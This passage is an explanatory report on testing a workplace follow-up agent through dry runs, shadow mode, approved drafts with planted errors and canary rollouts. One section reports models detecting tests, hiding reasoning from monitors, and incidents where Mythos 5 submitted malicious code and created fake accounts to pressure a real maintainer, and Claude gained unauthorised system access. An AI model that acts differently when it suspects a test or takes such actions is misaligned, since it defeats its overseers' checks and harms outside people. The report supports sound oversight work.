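A test set with a higher base rate makes the same agent look much better. *When2Speak* (2026) describes a dataset of 16,000 conversations in which an assistant has to decide when to speak, usually without being addressed. *Why2Speak* (2026), which uses this dataset, reports that the assistant should speak at about 13% of the decision points. At that rate, an agent with the same *s* and *f* would have a precision of 82%. The conversations are also synthetic, and only 2.8% of them need nothing from the assistant, whereas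 a company may have many channels where an agent should stay silent all day. The company needs to estimate the base rate in its own channels before it can use a score from such a dataset.

Accuracy also depends on how the tester counts moments. If the agent considers writing every minute instead of every hour, the log gains thousands of correct silences and accuracy approaches 100%, even if the agent sends the same messages. The number of unwanted messages per person is a more stable measure. If each of the 104 daily mistakes reached one person, the company's 400 employees would each get an average of 1.3 unwanted messages a week.

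Testers can also report the two kinds of mistake separately, as *Jarvis* (2026) does for an agent that joins spoken conversations. The agent responded to 76.9% of the false claims that called for a correction, and it stayed silent 97.4% of the time when participants resolved the issue themselves. The second figure was high largely because the agent waited to see whether a problem persisted, and it fell to 16% without the wait. The 2.6% rate of unneeded interventions is close to the 3% in the example, but it covers only moments when something had already gone wrong, and staying silent should be easier when nothing has.

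Missed messages are harder to count than unwanted ones because reviewers can read all 561 proposed messages but probably not all 9,439 silences. A random sample of 300 silences would contain an average of one missed message, and about 38% of such samples would contain none. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a similar example, where a natural sample of 100 items contains two defects, so overlooking one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The company could sample suspicious silences more heavily, such as those after a question that stayed unanswered for a day, but it would then have to weight the results to correct for this.

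### Where to stop the message

In a dry run, software intercepts the agent's final request to the chat service. Telling the agent not to send anything is not enough, because it might ignore the instruction. Another option is to have each sending function check a setting and write the message to a log instead of sending it, but if a developer forgets the check in one function, that function could still send real messages.

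GitHub puts the barrier further from the agent. In its system for automating work on code repositories, the agent can read but not write. It submits each action as a structured request, which a gateway checks and adds to a file. A separate job holds the credentials for carrying out the requests. In *staged mode*, that job publishes a preview of the changes instead of making them. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains that users can turn this on for one type of output at a time. The made-up company could copy this design to preview its agent's meeting invitations while letting its answers go out. Developers who add their own outputs, such as a Slack notification, have to write the check for staged mode themselves.

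An agent whose messages are withheld can still reach people in other ways. Plain, a customer support company, offers a test mode in which its agent works on real support requests without replying to customers or changing the requests. But if the agent can't find an answer, it records a gap in the company's documentation, and once a second customer asks the same question, the software creates a task for the staff. The task may be useful, but it reaches people even though the agent is in test mode. Before a dry run, the made-up company should list every way its agent could reach someone, including tasks, calendar entries and notices that the agent has opened a file.

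### What to record

A log with only the text of each message would leave reviewers guessing why the agent wrote it. For the reminder to Tom, a fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Maya's question from 10 a.m. on Monday, still unanswered at 3 p.m. | Whether there was a need to act |
| Evidence read | The thread, Tom's calendar and the current version of the contract folder | Whether the agent used outdated or confidential material |
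| Recipients | Tom, in a private message | Whether anyone should be added or removed |
| Text | "Maya asked whether the supplier has signed. Could you let her know?" | Facts, tone and any commitments |
| Reason | Tom handles the contract and is at work today | Mistaken assumptions |
| Alternative of silence | Tom may answer tomorrow, and the order isn't due until Thursday | Whether waiting would have been better |

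The software should fill in the evidence and recipients in each log entry from what it observed, because agents sometimes misreport their own actions. It should list recipients by name, since a group called "finance" may include an outside contractor. The agent's stated reason for a message can help a reviewer find an error, but it may not be why the agent wrote the message.

Asking about silence draws attention to an option models tend to neglect. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, 92.8% of the models' explanations for deciding to speak cited the message's relevance, and only 0.14% addressed waiting for a later moment.

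The log also needs to record when the agent decides not to reply, so that reviewers can sample those decisions. Plain, for example, logs cases where its agent would not have responded because a message needed no reply. Each record should be made at the moment of the decision. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* advises against reconstructing predictions from logs later. It also recommends noting whether a person or a program made any later correction, because a tester could otherwise mistake another program's automatic edit for a colleague's judgement.

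### Who grades the log

A reviewer who reads the agent's message first may find it reasonable simply because it is well written. It would be better to show the reviewer the situation first, ask whether they would write to anyone, and then reveal the agent's proposal. *ProACT* (2026) similarly scores whether an agent was right to intervene separately from the quality of its writing, although a language model does the scoring.

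Reviewers also can't always judge a message as its recipient would. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* discusses a study of 195 medical questions from a public forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations, but nobody asked the patients. The company should therefore show a sample of the proposed messages to the people named in them and ask whether they would have wanted each one at the time.

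Asking a colleague about an unsent message can affect a discussion that is still going on. If the tester asks Tom on Monday afternoon whether he would like a reminder about Maya's question, the tester has already reminded him. The tester can wait until somebody has settled the matter, but by then Tom knows how it ended and may have forgotten how busy he was. Asking him immediately gives a fresher answer, but the tester must then drop the rest of that thread from the comparison. Either way, someone with the right access must read the message first. If the agent's mistake was to offer Tom confidential information, showing him the message would cause the disclosure that the dry run had prevented.

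When a message would go to a channel, the company should ask several channel members about it and keep their answers separate, because an average could hide one person's strong objection.

### An agent that waits for a reply

When the software intercepts a message, it has to return a result to the agent. Suppose it returns "sent" after the reminder to Tom. If Tom doesn't answer, the agent may remind him again and then write to his manager. The log would contain a complaint that Tom ignored two messages he never got.

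A dry run can also distort the count of messages. Suppose 100 people will answer only if reminded, and the agent sends each of them up to three reminders. In a dry run, nobody receives the reminders, so nobody answers and the log contains 300 of them. If half of the recipients would have answered each real reminder, the agent would have sent 100, then 50, then 25, for a total of 175. The same error can make the agent look more effective than it is. If Tom happens to answer Maya the next morning, the agent may record in its memory that reminders work well on him, even though he never received one.

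If a dry run returns "blocked" when the agent sends a message, the agent may try email instead, ask an administrator for access or abandon the task. This might be useful for testing how it handles a refusal, but in normal use its messages would go through. If the dry run returns "sent", the agent could look for the message in the channel, fail to find it and begin to suspect a test.

One improvement is to return the same result in both modes. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the gateway returns "success" as soon as it has recorded a request, and a separate job acts on the request later. This happens in ordinary use too, so the agent can't tell from the result whether the action will take place. But "success" can be misleading. If an agent requests five new issues (GitHub's term for entries in a project's task list) and the limit is three, the later job rejects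 all five. "Queued" would be more accurate for the follow-up agent, and it would also be true in a dry run if the messages do go into a queue.

Neither word solves the problem of waiting for a reply. The simplest solution is to stop after the first intercepted message and start the next decision in a new session, using only the real history. The agent will then never react to a reminder that didn't arrive. But it may propose the same reminder every hour, because the real history contains no reminder to Tom. The tester should count these as one proposal. The tester still needs a simulated colleague to learn what the agent does after a reply, or after three days without one.

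This difficulty did not arise with the kidney model because its task ended once it had assessed each set of images. Someone running a silent trial of an agent has to decide what happens after the agent's first action.

### Staged mode and shadow evaluation

A preview can look fine even when the real action would go wrong, so GitHub treats staged mode and *shadow evaluation* as different tests. Staged mode previews what a workflow would do. In a shadow evaluation, the workflow makes real changes to a temporary target outside normal operations, and testers inspect the results. GitHub recommends starting with reports only, then moving to staged mode, then to shadow evaluation if the process of making changes needs testing, and finally to direct changes to the live system.

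Suppose two sessions of the follow-up agent notice Maya's question at the same time. Each logs one sensible reminder, and a reviewer who grades the previews one at a time may approve both. If the agent instead writes to dummy accounts in a test workspace, the tester will see two identical messages arrive in Tom's account. This test could also reveal a meeting booked in the wrong time zone or a document shared with edit access by mistake. It can't show whether colleagues would be bothered by what the agent does, because no real colleagues use the dummy accounts.

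Other companies use "shadow" for different arrangements. In Microsoft's agent for customer service cases, shadow mode lets administrators see what the agent would do on live cases without the agent sending emails or updating records. A separate setting has the agent draft emails for a representative to review and send. Freshdesk's *Deploy Email AI Agent in shadow mode* uses the name for a mode more like this second setting. The agent's draft appears as a private note in the customer's ticket, and the representative can paste it into the reply. Plain used to call its test mode "Shadow", and its software labels the results as a dry run.

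| Vendor's term | Where the agent's output goes | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: shadow test | To a comparison with the current version | Shadow mode |
| Microsoft: shadow mode | To a results page for administrators | Shadow mode with a dry run |
| Plain: test mode | To private entries that support staff can read | Dry run on live messages, visible to staff |
| Freshdesk: shadow mode | To the representative who will answer the customer | Approved draft |
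| GitHub: staged mode | To a preview | Dry run |
| GitHub: shadow evaluation | To a temporary target, as real changes | Test in a simulated workplace |

Freshdesk suggests comparing the agent's drafts with the replies that representatives finally send. But a representative who pastes in a draft will match it exactly, and one who writes a new reply may still borrow from it. Kwong and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the model's predictions from the clinicians. A company that wants an independent comparison has to hide the drafts from its staff too, whatever the product calls the mode.

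### No message, no reaction

The model's predictions didn't affect whether the children in the kidney trial needed surgery, so the researchers could wait and see whether the predictions were right. A reminder is meant to change what happens next, so a dry run can't show whether it would have worked.

Shadow mode provides half of the comparison that the company needs. In the earlier invented example, a manager had a 30% chance of approving a purchase today without a reminder and a 50% chance with one. The company can estimate the 30% by watching many such requests while it withholds the agent's reminders. It can't estimate the 50%, because nobody has had a reminder.

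*AI as an intervention* makes a similar distinction in medicine. A silent trial can measure how a model behaves under real conditions, but finding out whether it improves patients' health takes randomised trials or other methods of estimating cause and effect. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* warns that a live model can appear to get worse because it has affected the outcomes it predicts. If the follow-up agent warned that a deadline was at risk and the team met it because of the warning, the correct warning would look like a false alarm.

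Recipients who are asked about withheld messages can only predict how they would have reacted, though their predictions are often useful. Tom can probably tell whether a reminder is rude. He is less likely to foresee that he will stop helping in a channel because the agent always answers first, which happened to some people at Google. *When Should AI Chime In?* likewise collected judgements about one message at a time, so it can't show how earlier interruptions change people's patience.

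## Whether an agent acts the same when it suspects a test

A company that tests its agent with simulations, replays or dry runs assumes that the agent would write the same messages to people it believed were real colleagues. An agent with evaluation awareness may suspect a test and write something different. The company would then not have measured how the agent behaves with live authority, when it believes the recipients are real.

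Let *k* be the share of cases in which the agent suspects a test, F₁ its failure rate in those cases, and F₀ its failure rate in the others.

Measured failure rate = *k* × F₁ + (1 − *k*) × F₀

Suppose the follow-up agent writes a harmful message once in 1,000 cases when it suspects a test and five times in 1,000 when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of simulated cases and 5% of live ones, its failure rate is 1.4 per 1,000 in simulation and 4.8 per 1,000 in live use.

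An agent can also make the opposite error. If it believes its colleagues are invented, it may be careless with their secrets because it thinks nobody could be hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, call this belief simulation awareness and treat it separately from the suspicion that somebody is checking the model's conduct.

If F₁ and F₀ are equal, suspicion does not bias the test result, however common it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance". A tester therefore needs to know both how often the agent suspects a test and how much suspicion changes what it does.

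### Asking the model to pick out the tests

A tester can show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Williams and colleagues did this to check OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of its own real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation.

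Many of the evaluations were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came largely from people who were trying the model out or wanted help with schoolwork. Some suspicion is therefore normal, and a realistic test should aim to match the rate of suspicion in live use. Replayed conversations came very close to that rate, but they were ordinary chats in which the model wrote only one new reply.

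Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a list of 20 and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for telling evaluations from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

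Whether a model labels a transcript as a test depends heavily on the question it is asked. On two benchmarks of coding and office work, GPT-5.4 almost never labelled a transcript as a test when asked about the motive behind it, but labelled about nine in ten or more of the same transcripts as tests when asked where they came from.

A model can recognise a test when asked whether it is being tested, yet never consider the possibility while working, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit. The question itself may also make the model suspicious, and nobody has established that models answer it honestly.

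The benchmark also exposed a problem with replay. About 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the transcript, mainly because of its style, and regenerating up to nine of the last messages didn't remove the effect. The made-up company's archive contains only people's messages, so this shouldn't matter before launch, but it could when the company later tests an update on threads that the old version helped write.

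### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester can search that reasoning for remarks about being tested. This can reveal suspicion that arises during the work, and it doesn't prompt the model to suspect a test. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 0.018% of real conversations. In two groups of alignment evaluations, it did so in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases.

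Newer models can be far more suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

At that rate, 1,000 test runs would include only about 40 in which the model voiced no suspicion. If it behaved well in all 40, its failure rate in such runs could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. The other 960 runs would help estimate that rate only if the tester knew that suspicion didn't change the model's behavior.

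Even the 40 may include some in which the model suspected a test without writing it down. In one set of simulated cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its reasoning transcripts. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model almost never suspected a test.

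Written reasoning may also become less informative. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though AISI did not measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

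Anthropic can look inside its models for signs that they are aware of a test but don't write it down. According to cheema, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the same post, cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. A company that pays to use a model through a chat service is unlikely to get that access.

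### Changing the clues

A tester can also give the agent the same task twice, changing only the clues that suggest a test, and compare the agent's behavior. This measures how the clues affect behavior and doesn't require access to the agent's reasoning. But the tester can change only clues that somebody has thought of, and the agent may not notice or believe the change. The change may also affect the agent for reasons unrelated to whether it suspects a test. If the tester replaces Tom's empty calendar with a full one, the agent may hold back its reminder because Tom looks busy.

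AISI's researchers used this method after one of its own tests reached real people. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

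In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether believing this led the model to attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the decision in a simulation with no internet access. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels of added detail, from none to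 all 16, and had the model resume its task 25 times at each level.

The added details did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every trial. The researchers counted both preparing and attempting a harmful action as continuing. But when they stopped and asked the model directly, about four details were enough for it to answer correctly, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task.

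An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials, though even that is a poor result for such a clear instruction.

A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. Mythos 5 took ordinary details, such as a profile that mentioned AI coding tools or invited feedback, as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Sometimes it cited the year, 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, from any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

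The replay was a simulation, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it recognised this too often. The model was also working on a hard hacking task with its cybersecurity safeguards off, which is very different from reminding Tom about a contract. But the gap between answers and actions still matters for the company's tests. If the company asks its agent whether to mention a supplier's debts in a channel that includes a guest, a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent would avoid mentioning them while working on something else.

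### Why newer models look safer

AISI's researchers also ran 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models recognised the scenarios as alignment tests much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI's researchers think their results can't settle the question.

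GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it had stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed they were real.

Dismissing such failures would be a mistake, because models can also be wrong about being in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated. If the follow-up agent leaks a closure plan to an invented channel, the company should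 count the leak even if the agent wrote that the channel was fake.

### What a workplace test can disguise

Inconsistent data and tool responses can reveal a test, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out. The made-up company can remove many of these signs from a simulated workplace, provided its staff agree to have their records used.

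| Sign of a test | How the company can remove it | What may still look wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | Keep the real organisation chart and change each name everywhere it appears | People with no trace outside the copy |
| Empty calendars | Copy several months of real calendars | Meetings that nobody moves after the date of the copy |
| Instant replies | Take the delays from the chat archive, including nights and holidays | Clocks that disagree when the tester skips the waiting time |
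| Complete, polite sentences | Model the messages on the short and careless ones people send | Colleagues who never mention anything from outside the chat |
| Only relevant material | Add finished threads, automated notices and other people's tasks | One dangerous document that stands out from the rest |

The last row is the hardest to fix because a realistic workplace offers few chances to do harm. The company would need roughly 23,000 independent cases under each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000. It will therefore want to stage additional situations where the agent could do harm, such as an innocent question in a channel whose members must not see the answer. One such coincidence is believable, but an agent that meets one every hour has good reason to suspect a test.

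The tester also has to simulate the effects of the agent's messages. After a real reminder, Tom may edit the contract, the supplier may send an email, and the finance department may move a payment. A simulated Tom can write that all this has happened, but an agent that checks the other systems will notice if nothing has changed.

Shadow mode avoids most of these problems because the incoming messages, calendars and documents are real. Until the software withholds the agent's first message, the agent sees almost the same clues as it would in live use. The company can check its simulation against those first decisions by rebuilding a sample of the same moments with invented names and copied calendars, then comparing how often the agent writes, to whom and what it reveals. A clear difference would mean that something in the simulation affects the agent's conduct, though the cause might be a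 missing document rather than suspicion of a test.

Even in shadow mode, the agent may find evidence that it is being tested, because it reads team channels and shared documents. The company can store the test plan where the agent can't open it, but a colleague may still ask in a channel whether the new bot is live yet.

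## Approved drafts and canary rollouts

Approved drafts and canary rollouts both reach real colleagues, so a mistake can now hurt someone. Approved drafts limit what the agent can do without approval, while canary rollouts limit how many people it can reach.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of the follow-up agent's drafts. That sounds like a good mark for the agent, but it depends just as much on the reviewers. Call a draft *bad* if it should not go out, whether it is harmful or only a nuisance. Let *b* be the share of drafts that are bad, and let *c* be the *catch rate*, the share of bad drafts that reviewers reject. If reviewers never reject a good draft, then

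Share of drafts rejected = *b* × *c*

Share of drafts that are bad and go out = *b* × (1 − *c*)

With a catch rate of 60% and 5% of drafts rejected, 8.3% of the drafts were bad and 3.3% were bad and went out anyway. Of the agent's 200 drafts a day, reviewers would stop 10 and let about 7 bad ones through. Other catch rates fit the same approval rate equally well:

| Catch rate | Bad drafts, as a share of all drafts | Bad drafts sent, as a share of all drafts |
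|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

Reviewers also reject good drafts, perhaps because they would have worded them differently. If they reject 2% of good drafts and catch 60% of bad ones, then 5.2% of all drafts were bad, and 2.1% of all drafts were bad and still went out. Someone therefore has to check the rejected drafts before using them for any estimate.

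A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic found that the average number of times its staff intervened in a session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so it probably needed less help. Without that second measure, the fall could also have meant that people had stopped paying attention.

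### How often people approve

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

To measure how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

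The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the requests. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers blocked only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. People may add more when they review messages, because a program can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it may take a teammate to know that a poster isn't ready.

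A study of doctors is closer to the follow-up agent's work. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them did not adequately address the errors. Yet 75% considered the drafts safe. The sample was small, but the physicians were experts reading text in their own field.

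*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they were offered in everyday work. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

The contrast with Claude Code's 97% is probably due largely to what happens when a person declines. A clinician can ignore a draft and either write a reply or move on, but a developer who refuses a command interrupts work they asked for. Approval rates therefore partly reflect how convenient it is to decline.

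What counts as approval also matters. In the Dutch hospital trial described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of 919 messages, but kept more than 10% of its text for only 25% (227 messages). The made-up company should save each draft alongside the version that was sent. If a reviewer rewrites a reminder before approving it, the recipient's reaction is weak evidence of how well the agent's own wording works.

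### Planting bad drafts

To measure the catch rate, the company can plant drafts it knows are bad among the real ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors this way and suggest that a reviewer who misses them may need a break, a different task or more training. They call the planted errors "canaries", which are unrelated to canary rollouts. The company's software must block each planted draft even if the reviewer approves it.

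Suppose that, over 20 working days, the follow-up agent writes 4,000 drafts and reviewers correctly reject 200 bad ones. They also reject 60 of 100 planted bad drafts. The estimated catch rate is 60%, so the agent wrote about 333 bad drafts, and about 133 of them were sent. Allowing only for chance in the planted sample, the number sent could plausibly be from 90 to 200. If reviewers had instead caught 12 of 20 planted drafts, the range would be roughly 55 to 320.

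Airports have used a similar method for years. Software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They needed about 100 planted images per screener to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for a screener call for at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

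Screeners who found more of the planted images were also better at finding real items that undercover testers carried through security. But they found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. The company's planted drafts could also be too easy to spot, which would make 60% an optimistic estimate.

The follow-up agent writes too few drafts for the company to rank its reviewers. If each of the 40 teams has one reviewer and the company plants six drafts a day, about the same proportion as at the airport, it will have 100 results across all reviewers in 17 working days. At that rate, showing 100 planted drafts to each reviewer would take more than two and a half years. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an employer could reuse this kind of monitoring to judge staff performance, so the company should get the reviewers'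 agreement first and report only the overall rate.

The planted drafts should contain mistakes that the agent has made in replay or shadow mode, in similar proportions. Reviewers may catch nearly every wrong date but miss most drafts addressed to a channel with a guest in it, so a test that planted only wrong dates would overestimate the catch rate. The planted drafts must not contain real secrets that the reviewer isn't allowed to see.

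Planting drafts also changes how people review. People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, and airports plant images partly to keep screeners alert, so the catch rate may fall when the planting stops. Between planted drafts, the company can watch for other signs of weak review that Mitchell and colleagues list, such as reviewers spending less time per draft while approving just as many.

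### Giving reviewers fewer drafts

Having people review only some drafts may be safer than having them review every one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, and shows that, for AI agents, safety can be highest when people review only some of the actions.

Suppose an agent writes 200 drafts in a day and 10 of them are bad. Reviewers who read all 200 catch four of the bad ones, so six go out. If an automatic check instead sends reviewers only the 50 drafts it rates riskiest, and those include eight of the bad ones, the reviewers have more time for each draft and catch 80% of the bad ones they see. They stop an average of 6.4 bad drafts, and 3.6 go out. However, the agent now sends the other 150 drafts without human review, so the company needs to know how well the check chooses which drafts to review.

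Reviewers also need to see what their approval will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

A reviewer may not be able to judge a message from its text alone. For example, before approving a post about a supplier's money troubles, the reviewer has to know that one of the supplier's managers is in the channel. The approval request should therefore name any recipients from outside the company, list who can open each linked document, and show meeting times in every attendee's time zone.

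### Testing whether reminders work

Approved drafts can help the company answer questions that shadow mode could not, such as whether a reminder raises the chance that a manager approves a purchase the same day from 30% to 50%. The company can send a random half of the reminders that a reviewer has approved, withhold the rest, and compare how many purchases managers approve the same day in each group. It will need about 90 requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, assuming the requests are independent.

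Results from approved drafts apply only to reminders that a reviewer has screened. The agent may write differently once nobody checks its drafts, especially if it has learned to leave doubtful cases to the reviewer, so the company still has to watch what happens when the agent sends messages without review.

### Who gets the agent first

In a canary rollout, the company can let the agent act live with only certain people, channels or teams. Under any of these limits, the agent can still affect people outside the chosen group.

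| Unit | Example | Who else the agent can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The agent may remind Maya but not Tom | Everyone who shares a channel with Maya, if the agent answers her there |
| Channel | The agent may answer in one channel | The same people in their other channels, if they change their habits |
| Team | The agent may do all its work for one team | People elsewhere who get its meeting invitations and documents |

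Companies usually test new website features by assigning individual users at random. This works badly when people use the feature together. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* gives the example of a chat feature that only some members of a group can start, which would confuse the group. A software vendor can avoid this by assigning whole customer organisations, but in Microsoft's research the smallest effect those tests could detect was at least ten times as large as in tests that assigned individual users. The made-up company is a single organisation, so it can't assign whole organisations. The team is the most sensible unit because most of a person's daily messages come from their own team.

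The company should choose the canary teams at random from those that have agreed to take part and use the other willing teams for comparison. If it starts with the most eager volunteers, it may credit the agent with results that come from their enthusiasm. A manager who picks the teams may also avoid those with difficult projects, which are the most likely to expose the agent's mistakes.

### Effects outside the canary

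Random selection doesn't prevent interference. Suppose the follow-up agent adds 30 minutes of meetings a week for each person in the canary teams. It also invites people from other teams, adding 10 minutes a week for each of them. A comparison between the groups would show a difference of 20 minutes, which understates the agent's effect on the canary teams and misses the time everyone else lost.

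freeCodeCamp shows the same problem with invented data on 50,000 users in 50 workspaces. A feature adds 0.80 minutes to the sessions of people who have it and 0.20 minutes to those of people elsewhere who collaborate with them. An ordinary comparison of users puts the effect at 0.67 minutes, or 16% too low.

The company can reduce the problem by putting teams that work closely together in the same group. It should also record every message, invitation and document that reaches someone outside the canary, and ask the recipients what they thought of them. Comparing the other teams' figures with those from before the rollout may reveal changes that affected both groups, though a busy month could produce the same changes.

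Another solution is to stop the agent from contacting anyone outside the canary teams. This gives a cleaner comparison but leaves out some of the riskiest messages, because people in other teams often have different access rights. The company could allow these messages only as approved drafts until it has tested them separately.

### Why the number of teams matters

Results from the same team tend to be alike, and the *design effect* measures how much information this similarity costs:

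Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of observations from each team, and ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*. The correlation is 0 if observations from the same team are no more alike than those from different teams, and 1 if all observations from the same team are identical. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

Suppose ten canary teams get 100 messages each and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 messages carry as much information as 168 independent ones. More teams help much more than more time does:

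| Canary | Messages | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 teams, 100 messages each | 1,000 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 10 teams, 200 messages each | 2,000 | 10.95 | 183 |
| 20 teams, 50 messages each | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |

Ignoring this similarity will make the results look far more certain than they are. In freeCodeCamp's example, treating the 50,000 users as independent made the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from chance, about 19 times too small. The simplest fix is to average each team's results and compare those averages.

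The company can also adjust each team's result for its performance before the canary began. If one team answers questions within an hour and another takes two days, much of the difference between them is not caused by the agent. Microsoft suggests using data from the previous one or two weeks and found that the adjustment made its tests much more sensitive. Pairing similar organisations did not help, partly because it discarded more than half of the data when customers were new or stopped using the product. A company with 40 stable teams would lose less data by pairing them, but would have very few pairs.

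### What to measure

A canary rollout can reveal only the problems that someone measures or happens to notice. For the follow-up agent, the company should count harmful messages in each action class, requests to stop, and needless meetings, and measure how long questions go unanswered. It should also check whether people still answer each other, since some of Google's teams stopped doing so after an agent replied.

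A canary of four teams gets about 20 messages a day. At two minutes each, someone who knows the teams could read every message the same day in about 40 minutes. At 200 messages a day, this would take nearly seven hours, so the company should find out during the small canary how many harmful messages recipients fail to report.

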